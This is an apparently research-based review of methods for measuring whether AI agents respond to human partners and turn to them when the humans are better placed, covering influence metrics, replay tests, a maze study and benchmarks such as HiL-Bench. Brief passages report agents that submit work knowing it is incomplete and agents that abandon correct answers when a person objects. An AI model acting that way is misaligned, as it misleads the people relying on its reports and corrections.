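*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest counterpart for language models to the trigger and acceptance rates. Two agents work in separate parts of a kitchen with different equipment, and only one knows the recipe. The evaluators wrote out the action sequences that complete each of 30 tasks. A request counts as correct if it moves the partner further along such a sequence, and a response counts as correct if it moves the responder further along one. Sun and colleagues divide the number of correct requests or responses by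 the number of collaborations the task requires. An agent that never asks for help therefore scores zero on requests, whereas a non-acceptance rate is undefined for a human who never triggers anything.

The models tested date from around 2024. The best, GPT-4o, completed 94% of the easiest tasks and 4% of the hardest. But every task requires cooperation, so the results don't show whether a model would bypass a partner it didn't need.

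*DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in 20 kitchens. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra completed 35% of orders, compared with 21.3% for a scripted player that knew the exact location of every station. However, the same model controls both cooks, following the same instructions, and before each decision it normally receives a description of what the other cook is doing and where that cook is heading. A smooth handover in the three kitchens that require them therefore doesn't show how the model would treat a person.

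## Change what the human does and see whether the agent changes

A record of play can show that the agent picked up an onion the human had put on the counter, but not whether the agent would have gone to that spot anyway. To find out, a researcher can return the game to the moment before the human acted, change the human's action, and compare what the agent does next.

Most game-playing agents suit this test because the experimenter can read the probability of each action directly from the policy. A single comparison can show that an action's probability fell from 90% to 80%, a change that would be hard to notice by watching the game.

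### Measure how far the agent's choices shift

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) quantifies this comparison. It was designed to reward AI agents for affecting each other, so the influencer receives the score. To measure how responsive an agent is to a person, we can treat the human as the influencer and the agent as the one being influenced.

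Write h for what the human did, a for the agent's next action, and s for everything else that affects the agent's choice, including its memory of earlier steps. The first step is to average the agent's action probabilities over everything the human could have done instead (h′):

p(a | s) = Σ p(a | h′, s) · p(h′ | s), summed over h′

The second step is to measure how far the agent's actual probabilities are from this average:

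influence of h = Σ p(a | h, s) · ln [ p(a | h, s) / p(a | s) ], summed over a

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

For example, suppose the human is equally likely to pass an onion or walk away, and the agent can go to the counter or to the onion dispenser.

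| | Agent goes to the counter | Agent goes to the dispenser | Divergence from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human passes an onion** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.226 |
| **Human walks away** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.184 |
| **Average** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.205 |

The first divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats. The mean of the two divergences, 0.205, is the mutual information between the human's action and the agent's, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum here is ln 2, or 0.693, for an agent whose choice depends entirely on what the human does. An agent that ignores the human has the same probabilities in both rows and scores 0, regardless of how much reward the team earns.

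The result also depends on how often the human takes each action. If the human passes an onion 99% of the time, the average becomes (0.894, 0.106) and the mean influence falls from 0.205 to 0.010, even though the agent would respond to each action as before. The lower number correctly measures how much this human's choices affect the agent in practice, but a researcher comparing agents should give the human's possible actions the same weights for every agent.

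In Overcooked, both cooks act at once, so the agent can't respond to the human's move until the next step. The researcher should therefore carry out the human's move, let the kitchen change, and then read the agent's probabilities. Jaques and colleagues avoided this problem in their basic version by having the influencer act first.

### What the original experiments found

Jaques and colleagues tested their reward in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents earn individual rewards by collecting apples. A selfish agent does better in the short term, but everyone earns more if they all cooperate.

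In the first experiment, some agents received a bonus for influencing others through their actions. Their groups eventually earned more in total than groups of standard agents, which barely learned to play Harvest. In Cleanup, one agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so its movements indicated apples that a neighbouring agent couldn't see. The neighbour's action probabilities changed in response.

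In the second experiment, agents could also send each other symbols and received the bonus when a symbol changed what another agent did. Agents that responded more to these symbols tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. In the third experiment, each agent estimated its own influence by predicting what the others would do, instead of having access to their policies. This also increased the group's reward.

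In the second experiment, an agent's influence was above its own average in less than 10% of timesteps, because listeners changed their plans only occasionally. An average over a whole game could therefore be close to zero for an agent that responds at the few moments when it matters. It is better to choose those moments in advance and report the results for them separately.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent can influence another's actions uncooperatively, for instance by getting in its way. They argue that influence through messages doesn't have this problem, because a listener that trains only for its own reward can ignore a useless message. But that assumes the listener has learned which messages are useless.

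### A message can be informative without having any effect

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening, which people often treat as the same thing. Positive signalling means that a party's messages are related to what it observes or does, while positive listening means that a message changes what the recipient does. A human who sends an agent accurate warnings is signalling, but to find out whether the agent is listening, we have to check whether the warnings change its behaviour.

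Their experiment shows how misleading signalling can be. Two agents exchanged messages and then each chose an action, with a new random table of payoffs in every round. In the smallest version, with two actions and four possible messages, an agent's message helped predict its own next action (mutual information of 0.202), as if the agents had learned to announce their plans. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it. The relationship was almost as strong (0.198), although the messages could no longer help anyone. It arose because each agent used the same layers of a neural network to choose both its message and its action. With separate networks, it almost disappeared (0.028).

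Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication as a measure of listening. The experimenter tries every possible message in the same round, records how the recipient's action probabilities change, and calculates the mutual information between message and action. An agent that ignores every message should score 0, but the paper lists the lowest possible score in the smallest game as 1.386, which is the natural logarithm of 4, the number of messages. The calculation therefore seems to include an unintended constant. Subtracting it from the average of 1.408 leaves 0.022 nats, so the agents were hardly listening.

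The mutual information has to be calculated within each round and then averaged. An earlier measure pooled all the rounds first, which can miss an agent that responds perfectly to messages. Suppose a human tells the agent "I'm going left" or "I'm going right". In half the kitchens the agent should go the same way, and in the other half it should go the opposite way. An agent that always gets this right will go left half the time after either message, so the pooled data show no relationship between the message and the agent's action.

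Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found a similar problem in small language models playing repeated two-choice games. They replaced a message about mutual benefit with one about self-interest and measured the change in how often a model was expected to switch actions. For Gemma 2 9B, the change was 11.90 percentage points if the partner had just cooperated and 24.32 points in the opposite direction if the partner had not. Averaging the two cases would have hidden much of the model's sensitivity to the message.

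A simpler test is to block the messages and see whether the agent does worse, but Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on it. Neural networks often fail when their input looks different from what they saw in training, so the agent might do worse without the messages even if they contained nothing useful. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, add that the message channel gives the network extra capacity, which may help it learn even if the agents never use the channel to communicate.

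Replacing a message with another plausible one is therefore safer than replacing it with silence. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, suggest counting how many alternative messages would change what the agent does. If an agent reacts only to whether a message has arrived, only silence would change what it does, and the count is 1. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typed "north", "south", "east" or "west" to agents that had learned to hunt prey in a simple game. The agents became more likely to move in the direction named, which shows that they responded to the word itself.

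### A human can change what the agent achieves without changing what it does

Suppose an agent keeps walking into a closed door that opens only while a human stands on a switch. The agent does the same thing wherever the human is, so the human has no influence on its behaviour, but the human determines whether the agent gets through.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, introduced two training methods that reward this kind of effect. The first, exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI), is based on how much one party changes the probability of where the other ends up. With the human as party 1 and the agent as party 2, its reward is

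ln [ p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ]

The numerator is the probability of the agent's next state (s₂′) given both parties' states and actions, and the denominator is its probability given only the agent's own. If the human stands on the switch half the time, the agent's chance of getting through is 100% when the human is known to be on the switch and 50% when only the agent's state and action are known. The reward is therefore ln(1/0.5), or 0.693.

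The second method, exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI), also considers whether the new state is worth reaching. If we leave out immediate rewards and discounting, the relevant part is

[ 1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) ] × value of the new state

If reaching the next room is worth 10 points, this measure is (1 − 0.5/1) × 10 = 5. If the room is empty and leads nowhere, this measure is 0, but the first measure is still 0.693.

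Wang and colleagues tested both methods in a maze with four rooms, where switches opened three doors but only one door led to the reward. After 7,400 training updates, EITI still treated all three doors alike, whereas EDTI clearly picked out the switches for the door to the reward. The researchers included a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states in their value estimates because they wanted to encourage exploration. Someone who uses the formula to evaluate a finished agent should count only the task reward.

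Influence on behaviour measures responsiveness, while influence on value is closer to a measure of dependence. The warehouse robot that kept putting items on an empty bench would score zero for influence on behaviour and high for influence on value.

### Replay a conversation with one message changed

A language-model agent has no short list of moves, but software can save everything it has read and written so far. An evaluator can then change one human message, run the agent again from that point, and see what it does. Based on the studies below, a sensible procedure would be:

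1. Choose a moment when a good agent's next step should depend on what the human says.
2. Save the conversation, the agent's instructions and tools, and the state of the computer it is working on.
3. Write an edited message that changes one fact or request. Also write several harmless rewordings of the original that change about as many words.
4. Decide which outcomes count as different, such as "deletes the file", "keeps the file" and "asks first".
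5. Run every version many times from the saved state, with the same model and settings.
6. Compare the effect of the edit with the effect of the rewordings.

For example, a developer tells a coding agent that two customers still use an old export format. The evaluator writes a harmless rewording of this message and an edited version that says no customers use the format any more, then runs the agent 100 times with each of the three messages. The agent deletes the format in 10 runs with the original message, 14 with the rewording and 70 with the edit.

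The edit changed the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.7), the same numbers as in the onion example, so the influence is again 0.205 nats. For two equally weighted versions, this measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The rewording scores 0.002. The evaluator estimates the probabilities from a limited number of runs, so even two identical prompts would score about 0.0025 on average. The rewording's score is no larger than this chance level, and the edit's score is about 80 times as large.

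Rewording alone can change a model's answer about as often as the change being tested. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 919 medical questions and changed only the patient's gender. The answer changed in 14.9% of cases, but it also changed in 14.1% of cases when they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant once they allowed for rewording. Their method can still detect real effects, as it did when it found gender bias in models' guesses of people's occupations from short biographies.

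Yang and colleagues also found that comparing probabilities detects effects much better than counting changed answers. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, its most likely answer stays the same, so a count misses the shift.

The kind of rewording also affects how often an agent's answer changes. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested ten models, many of them small, on mathematics problems and questions that required several documents. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer about 20 percentage points more often than reordering the text, reformatting it or adding an irrelevant sentence. An evaluator who compares a rewritten request only with a formatting change will therefore tend to overestimate how much the agent responds to the meaning.

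In a follow-up with another model, Zhang and Guo found that paraphrases and synonyms usually left the agent's first action unchanged, but its reasoning diverged from the second step onwards. A test that measures only the next action could therefore miss a later response. In longer replays, though, the human's later messages may no longer fit. If the agent has already deleted the format, the developer's next question about it makes no sense. The evaluator can either stop the replay where the human would next have spoken or script the human's responses.

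### A replay study with real human messages

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) replayed messages from people who had solved board-game puzzles with an AI coach. They kept the conversation, the board and the model the same and had another model make small edits to one message. For instance, "Would a7 be a good move now?" became "What would be a good move now?"

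The coach gave the correct answer in 46% of replies when the person suggested a move, and in 94% when the edited message asked for a move instead. Changing a request for a move into a suggestion reduced the rate from 94% to 74%. Changing a question about the next move into one about the last move increased the share of replies that reported on the state of the board from 16% to 94%.

Li and colleagues compared the edited messages with the originals, not with harmless rewordings, so chance could explain some of the changes in the replies. But chance would have added and removed correct answers about equally often. In a larger set of 343 messages, asking for a move added the correct answer to 155 replies and removed it from only 10.

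Li and colleagues repeated the test with three other models, which all changed in the same direction but by different amounts. The increase in correct answers ranged from 18 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 55 for GPT-5.4. They attribute these differences to how often each model already gives the correct answer. A model that nearly always does has little room to improve, so a small change doesn't necessarily mean that it responds poorly to the human.

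The study is good evidence that current assistants respond to how a person asks for help. But it covers only the next reply, and the coach had no task of its own to continue. An agent halfway through a long job might be less responsive.

### Choose a realistic edit and interpret a zero carefully

The edited message should be one the person might really have sent. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of replacing sentences in a language model's own reasoning. Handwritten replacements and sentences from other contexts had little effect on the model's decisions, but replacements the model generated itself at that point had much larger effects. The model often ignored the less natural sentences or quickly overrode them. If the same is true of human messages, a clumsy edit could make a responsive agent look unresponsive. An evaluator could reduce this risk by asking the original participants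 to write the alternatives.

The same agent can also act differently on the same message by chance. Running each version many times averages out this variation. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a stricter approach that replays the agent with the same random draws. An unchanged message then produces the same actions, so any difference comes from the edit. This shows how the edit would have changed one particular run, but it requires control over how the model generates text, which users of commercial models may not have.

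If the edit makes no difference, the agent may have ignored the human, but there are other explanations. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) lists three reasons why information fails to help: the message omits something essential, the sender never sends the relevant evidence, or the recipient doesn't use it correctly. Only the last is the agent's fault. The agent may also have already known the information. In the experiment by Lowe and colleagues, the payoff tables revealed nearly everything the messages could add. Likewise, the coding agent might find the two customers in the logs, and then it would be right to keep the format despite the edited message.

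### If only the records exist

Sometimes researchers can't rerun the agent, for example because the company has withdrawn the model. They then have to look for signs of influence in the order of events.

Transfer entropy is one way to do this. It measures how much the human's last action improves a prediction of the agent's next action, compared with a prediction based only on what the agent did last:

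transfer entropy = Σ p(aₜ₊₁, aₜ, hₜ) · ln [ p(aₜ₊₁ | aₜ, hₜ) / p(aₜ₊₁ | aₜ) ]

The ratio has the same form as the one in EITI, but with actions instead of states. Researchers can also include more than one past action.

Unlike a replay, this method can find influence where there is none. Suppose a bell rings at random in half of all timesteps. The human goes to the pot one step after each bell, and the agent fetches a dish two steps after it. Neither responds to the other, but the human's action perfectly predicts the agent's next action, so the transfer entropy is 0.693 nats, the highest possible value for two equally likely actions. If a researcher made the human stand still, the agent would fetch the dish anyway.

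The bell is a common cause. If the record includes it, a researcher can add it to both predictions, and the transfer entropy falls to zero. But records often leave out things that both parties can see. The method can also miss real influence. If the human does the same thing at every step, the record has no variation to learn from, so the method can't detect that the agent would respond immediately to a change.

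Convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology, works with continuous data such as positions. It assumes that if the human affects the agent, the agent's path will contain traces of what the human did. The researcher finds earlier moments when the agent was moving in a similar way and uses the human's positions at those moments to estimate where the human is now. If the estimates improve as the record gets longer, this counts as evidence that the human influences the agent.

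*Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Barton, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a game in which three predators chase a faster prey. The paper compared three kinds of predator. Chasers went straight for the prey and ignored each other. Spring predators also chased the prey, but simulated springs linked their movements. The third kind were trained with reinforcement learning, using information about each other's actions.

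| Predators | Average reward | Influence on each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Chasers** | 1.85 | None detectable |
| **Spring predators** | 4.29 | Strong |
| **Trained predators** | 13.70 | Very little |

The trained predators earned by far the most reward, but they influenced each other only slightly more than the chasers did. Barton and colleagues conclude that a high reward is not enough to show collaboration.

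Two predators chasing the same prey will move in similar ways even if they ignore each other, so Barton and colleagues made one predator stop chasing and move like a double pendulum, then checked whether the others responded. This solves the problem but requires an experiment, so it can't be done with old records. The trained predators had also presumably never met a partner that moved this way, and they might respond more to a normal one. Jaques and colleagues also object that the method becomes less reliable when behaviour is partly random, as human behaviour usually is.

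### Influence is not usefulness

*Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018) proposes defining collaboration as the amount of causal influence between agents' actions. This definition would count some terrible partners as collaborators. In the onion kitchen from the discussion of interdependence theory, collecting onions from the counter earns 10 points if the human passes them and 2 if not, while fetching them earns 4 or 8, respectively. Suppose the human is equally likely to do either, and three agents can see what the human has chosen.

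| Agent | Influence of the human | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Collects onions only when the human passes them** | 0.693 | 9 |
| **Always fetches its own onions** | 0 | 6 |
| **Collects onions only when the human doesn't pass them** | 0.693 | 3 |

The first and third agents are equally responsive, but the third does worse than the agent that ignores the human.

Real agents can also react strongly to messages that contain nothing relevant. Lorè and colleagues replayed the same decisions with different messages and measured how often each model would be expected to switch between actions. For Falcon 3 7B, a real message from the partner reduced switching by 4.40 percentage points compared with no message, but unrelated dummy text reduced it by 4.82. For Qwen 2.5 7B, dummy text reduced switching by 7.39 points, but the same text formatted as a message from the partner increased it by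 8.19. These are small models playing with other AI agents, so the numbers may not apply to stronger models or human partners.

Receiving a message can improve results even when its content is irrelevant. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studied pairs of language models that exchange internal data instead of text. On a set of hard mathematics problems, receiving a message increased one model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. A message about a completely different problem increased it by 8.33 points, so only 6.67 points came from information about the problem being solved. On easier problems, receiving any message lowered accuracy by 6.17 points and the message's content raised it by 5.17, for a net loss of 1 point. Someone who compared only the scores with and without messages would have concluded that the content made almost no difference.

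A helpful message may also have only a small effect on what the agent does. *Beyond Task Relevance* (2026) treats a message's usefulness and its influence on the recipient as separate quantities. A short report that something has failed can improve the result while leaving the recipient free to find its own solution, but a complete solution influences the recipient much more. A developer who writes "this test fails on older phones" may have less measurable influence than one who pastes in 200 lines of bad code.

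Evaluators can check usefulness by scoring the result of each replay as well as the agent's choice. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) does this for language models that exchange text. It measures how much a message changes the recipient's answer, then checks whether the message corrected a mistake or reinforced one that both models had made. A test with a human should include some wrong messages, because an agent that gives up a correct answer whenever a person objects would get a high influence score but be worse for a person who relies on it to catch mistakes.

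## Test whether the agent turns to the human when the human is better placed

Replays show how an agent reacts after a person has said or done something, but not whether it would have gone to that person unprompted. Counting how often it does so is not enough to judge the agent, because high and low counts are both ambiguous. If an agent that processes invoices refers 5% of them to a bookkeeper, it may have settled the rest correctly or guessed. If it refers 60%, it may be careful about unclear invoices or just bad at reading them.

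In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li and colleagues deal with this by measuring each model's solo baseline alongside the count and designing the task so that they know in each game whether the human is better placed than the agent, and by how much.

### A maze that either partner can finish

The agent and the human each control one avatar in a five-by-five maze with a shared exit. The game ends when either avatar gets out, and the aim is to use as few turns as possible. Only one avatar moves per turn, and the model decides how to use each turn:

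- **Move:** it moves its own avatar one cell.
- **Guide:** it gives the turn to the human and recommends a direction, which the human can ignore.
- **Defer:** it gives the turn to the human without a recommendation.

The model receives a text description of the whole maze and both avatars' positions, while the human sees only a small area around their own avatar. The avatars can't block each other, and only one route connects any two cells, so each avatar's distance to the exit is known exactly.

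The human's advantage is the agent's distance from the exit minus the human's. At −2, the agent is five moves away and the human is seven. At 0, both start in the same cell, five moves away. At +2, the agent is seven moves away and the human is five. The prompt never states these distances, so the model has to work them out from the map.

Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 27B, and two Cohere models, Command A+ and the older Command R. Each model first solved 50 mazes alone, with ten turns to complete a five-move route. Four people then each played ten mazes with every model at each of the three advantages, for a total of 480 games, 40 per model at each advantage. The main result is what the model did on its first turn.

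| Model | Solo mazes finished | Moved itself first, advantage −2 | Advantage 0 | Advantage +2 | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT 5.6 Sol** | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.175 | 0.825 |
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 98% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.175 | 0.825 |
| **Command A+** | 100% | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.225 | 0.738 |
| **Command R** | 22% | 0.700 | 0.450 | 0.575 | 0.000 |

Selectivity is how much more often the model involves the human when the human is closer than when not. Li and colleagues calculate it from the share of games in which the model moved itself first:

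selectivity = (share at −2 + share at 0) / 2 − share at +2

For GPT 5.6 Sol, this is 1.000 − 0.175 = 0.825. For Command R, the average of 0.700 and 0.450 is 0.575, and 0.575 − 0.575 = 0.

Counting how often each model involved the human would have ranked these two models the other way round. Over all three advantages, Command R involved the human on 42.5% of first turns and GPT 5.6 Sol on 27.5%, so Command R would have looked more collaborative. But Command R turned to the human no more often when that was the better choice than when it wasn't.

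The selectivity scores are imprecise because there are so few games. The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 1.00 for GPT 5.6 Sol and from −0.29 to 0.28 for Command R, so Command R may be slightly selective in either direction. Command R's score also depends on how we treat ties, and rises from 0 to 0.125 if we leave them out and compare only −2 with +2.

### Finishing the maze doesn't reveal bypassing

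An agent that ignored a human who was two moves closer would still get out in seven turns, well within the limit of ten. Its completion rate could be 100%, and only the number of turns would show that it had failed to use the human's better position.

The turn counts also show how serious the capable models' mistakes were. When the human was closer, Qwen moved itself first in 17.5% of games, and its games lasted 5.18 turns on average, as we would expect if each wrong first move lost it one turn before it switched to the human. Over whole games in this condition, it moved itself on only 3% of turns.

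Command A+'s results show that choosing the right partner isn't enough for a team to do well. When the human was closer to the exit, Command A+ turned to the human on 77.5% of first turns, but the team finished only 87.5% of these games and averaged 6.78 turns, counting unfinished games as ten. A perfect navigator could have reached the exit alone in seven. About 18% of the directions Command A+ chose in these games brought the avatar no closer to the exit, so its advice lost much of the advantage of the human's closer start. Whether a pair does better than its members would alone has to be estimated separately.

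No model deferred to the human on its first turn in any of the 480 games. Whenever the models involved the human on that turn, they also recommended a direction. Deferring stayed rare later, at 3% of turns or less. Recommending a direction makes sense when the model has the map and the human can see only a few cells, but it means the models mostly used the human's position and had little reason to rely on the human's judgement.

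### What the maze leaves open

The four people who played co-wrote the study, so they knew its purpose, and four people are too few to represent human partners in general. The prompt also called the partner a "teammate" and never mentioned a human, so the results show how models treat a partner without knowing whether it is human. A model might hand over more or fewer turns if it knew its partner was a person.

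The human's advantage came only from their position in the maze, which the model could see on the map. Outside a maze, people are usually better placed because they know something the agent doesn't or can do something it can't, and the agent may not be able to tell this in advance.

Command R's zero is also hard to interpret. To detect that the human is closer, a model has to find two routes and compare their lengths, and Command R lacked that skill when it played alone. It may have failed to favor closer partners only because it couldn't tell which partner was closer. A follow-up could test this by putting both distances in the prompt. If Command R then became selective, its problem was finding routes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the association they found among four models doesn't show that capability causes selectivity. They also warn against using the results to justify less human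 oversight of consequential work, since oversight may be necessary even when the agent needs no help.

### Five tests in which the partner has something the agent lacks

Other studies give the human, or a stand-in, information or control rather than a better position. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removes facts from programming tasks and tests whether the agent asks for them. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a support agent guides a customer through fixing a phone. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), people and agents work on the same document. *Kolab* follows professionals doing their own work with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, introduced in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), puts a model in a team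 where others hold some of the facts.

| Test | What only the partner has | Who the partner is | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HiL-Bench** (Trinh and colleagues) | Three to five facts that the task needs | A language model that returns prepared answers | Whether the agent asks about the gaps, how many questions miss, and whether it solves the task |
| **τ²-Bench** telecom (Barres and colleagues) | Control of the phone | A language model playing a customer | Whether the phone works at the end |
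| **Collaborative Gym** (Shao and colleagues) | Preferences and expertise | Real people in one version, a language model in the other | Delivery, quality, balance of initiative and satisfaction |
| ***Kolab*** | Professional knowledge, their own software and the final say | Real professionals | Whether models can predict what the professionals do with the agent's work and how they rate it |
| **Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark** (Wu and colleagues) | Private facts, among other things | Scripts and language models | Whether the model does what a good teammate would |

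### Facts that the agent has to ask for

The 300 tasks in HiL-Bench come from existing tests of software engineering and database queries. Trained annotators created three to five gaps in each task by removing facts, making them ambiguous or contradicting them. For example, one database task is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, without a definition of "quick". The agent can call a function named ask_human, but an older language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers in place of a human. It compares the agent's question with the list of gaps and returns the prepared answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

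Many of the gaps appear only once the work is under way, so an agent can't do well just by reading the instructions carefully and asking all its questions at the start. When Trinh and colleagues removed the tools for exploring the database, the share of gaps that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

Two checks take the place of the maze's solo baseline. Without the ability to ask, models must solve a task no more than 5% of the time, which confirms that they need the answers. With all the answers supplied, at least one model must solve close to 90%, which confirms that the answers are enough. The second check is needed because a test that passed only the first might be too hard for every model, in which case failing it would not be evidence about asking.

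To score the questions, Trinh and colleagues combine two percentages. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. Their score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions and four of them cover four of the five gaps, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. But a question counts as relevant if it targets any gap, apparently including one that the agent has already asked about. An agent could therefore repeat the same good question ten times and keep a precision of 100%, even though the repetition would annoy a real colleague.

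In spring 2026, asking for missing information was a serious weakness of AI agents. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for some of it. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

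Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Meta's Muse Wonder scores 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3% and GPT 6 Astra 65.3%. GPT 5.6 Sol, which was so selective in the maze, scores only 32.3%. The leaderboard doesn't label these numbers, but they seem more likely to be the share of tasks solved than Ask-F1. Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3%, up from 24% at launch, so Scale Labs may have changed how it runs the test. Some of the progress since spring may come from that change rather than from better models.

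GPT 5.6 Sol's results differed between the maze and HiL-Bench. In the maze, it could see where the human was and calculate who was closer. In HiL-Bench, an agent first has to notice that it doesn't know something. Selectivity measured where the human's advantage is visible may therefore be a poor predictor of an agent's behaviour where it isn't.

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so an agent always needs to ask at least one question. In the terms used for Overcooked kitchens, cooperation is always required. Irrelevant questions lower an agent's precision, but an agent that had learned to expect a few gaps in every task could still do well by looking for them. The test wouldn't show whether that agent would refrain from asking when it had everything it needed.

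### A phone that only the customer can touch

In the telecom part of τ²-Bench, the agent can look up and change the company's records, but only the customer can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. GPT-4.1 plays the customer, using 30 functions that operate a simulated phone. Barres and colleagues limited the customer to reacting to the agent's requests, so that it wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

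Each of the 114 tasks was run in three versions. In the standard version, the agent has to guide the customer. In the no-user version, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and operates the phone itself. In the third, the agent still has to guide the customer but receives the full list of steps that will fix the phone. The no-user version is a useful control because it helps separate failing to diagnose the fault from failing to get the customer to fix it.

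GPT-4.1's success rate fell by 18 percentage points, and o4-mini's by 25, when they had to guide the customer instead of operating the phone themselves. The simulated customer's mistakes explain only some of that drop. Annotators checked 50 conversations and found three in which the customer made the task impossible. On tasks that needed more than seven actions, both models' success rates were close to zero when they had to guide the customer. Letting the models operate the phone helped less on these tasks than on short ones, so guiding the customer wasn't their only difficulty.

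These models date from early 2025. The test no longer distinguishes between the best models, since the top three on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* leaderboard score between 98.8% and 99.1%.

Even a perfect score on the telecom tasks wouldn't show that an agent turns to the customer only when it should, because these tasks require cooperation too. They are also scored only on the final state of the phone and the account, so an agent that made the customer restart the phone five times for no reason would get full marks. To test whether an agent turns to the customer at the right time, a researcher could let both of them change some of the settings and count how often the agent asks the customer to do something it could have done itself.

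### Simulated people are too easy to work with

Researchers use simulated partners because they are cheap and make tests repeatable, but the choice of simulator can affect the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on an earlier set of customer-service tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. They also compared simulated customers with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

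*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks of the same kind. The simulators gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Both differences can hide an agent's failure to ask, because the agent already has facts it would otherwise need to request, and its carelessness draws fewer objections from the customer.

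*UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent, because a user that leaks information or stops early changes the task even if the reward stays the same. HiL-Bench avoids most of these problems by limiting its simulated human to fixed answers. But this makes the human unrealistically reliable, since it always replies at once, is never wrong, and never says it is unsure or suggests asking someone else.

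### Preferences and professional judgement

Collaborative Gym covers three tasks: planning a trip, writing a survey of related research, and analysing a table of data. The person knows things the agent doesn't, but they are less definite than a missing fact. For example, a traveller may prefer museums to beaches without having said so, and a researcher may have firm views about which papers belong together.

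Shao and colleagues ran the tasks with 99 real people over 150 sessions, using an agent built on GPT-4o. They compared each joint result with a fully autonomous agent's result for the same request. Users preferred the joint result for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of research surveys, though they may have favoured work they had helped to produce.

In the simulated version, GPT-4o played the human and received hidden information about what the person wanted. When GPT-4o was also the agent, the benefit of working with the human on travel plans depended on how failures were counted. Alone, it delivered 87.3% of the plans within the step limit, with an average quality of 0.591 out of 1. With the simulated human and an extra planning step, it delivered 73.5%, with an average quality of 0.667. These averages include only delivered plans. If undelivered plans count as zero, GPT-4o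 scored 0.516 alone and 0.490 with the human, so the improvement disappears. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still improved when failures were counted this way, from 0.571 alone to 0.642 with the human.

Their measure of shared initiative doesn't capture selectivity either. They calculate how evenly the partners split the messages that steer the work. The score is 1 if each partner sends half of them, about 0.47 if one sends nine out of ten, and 0 if one sends them all. An agent that took the lead only when it was better placed could score badly on a task where it was nearly always better placed. Users were most satisfied with data analysis, where the agent did most of the work and initiative was less evenly shared than in travel planning.

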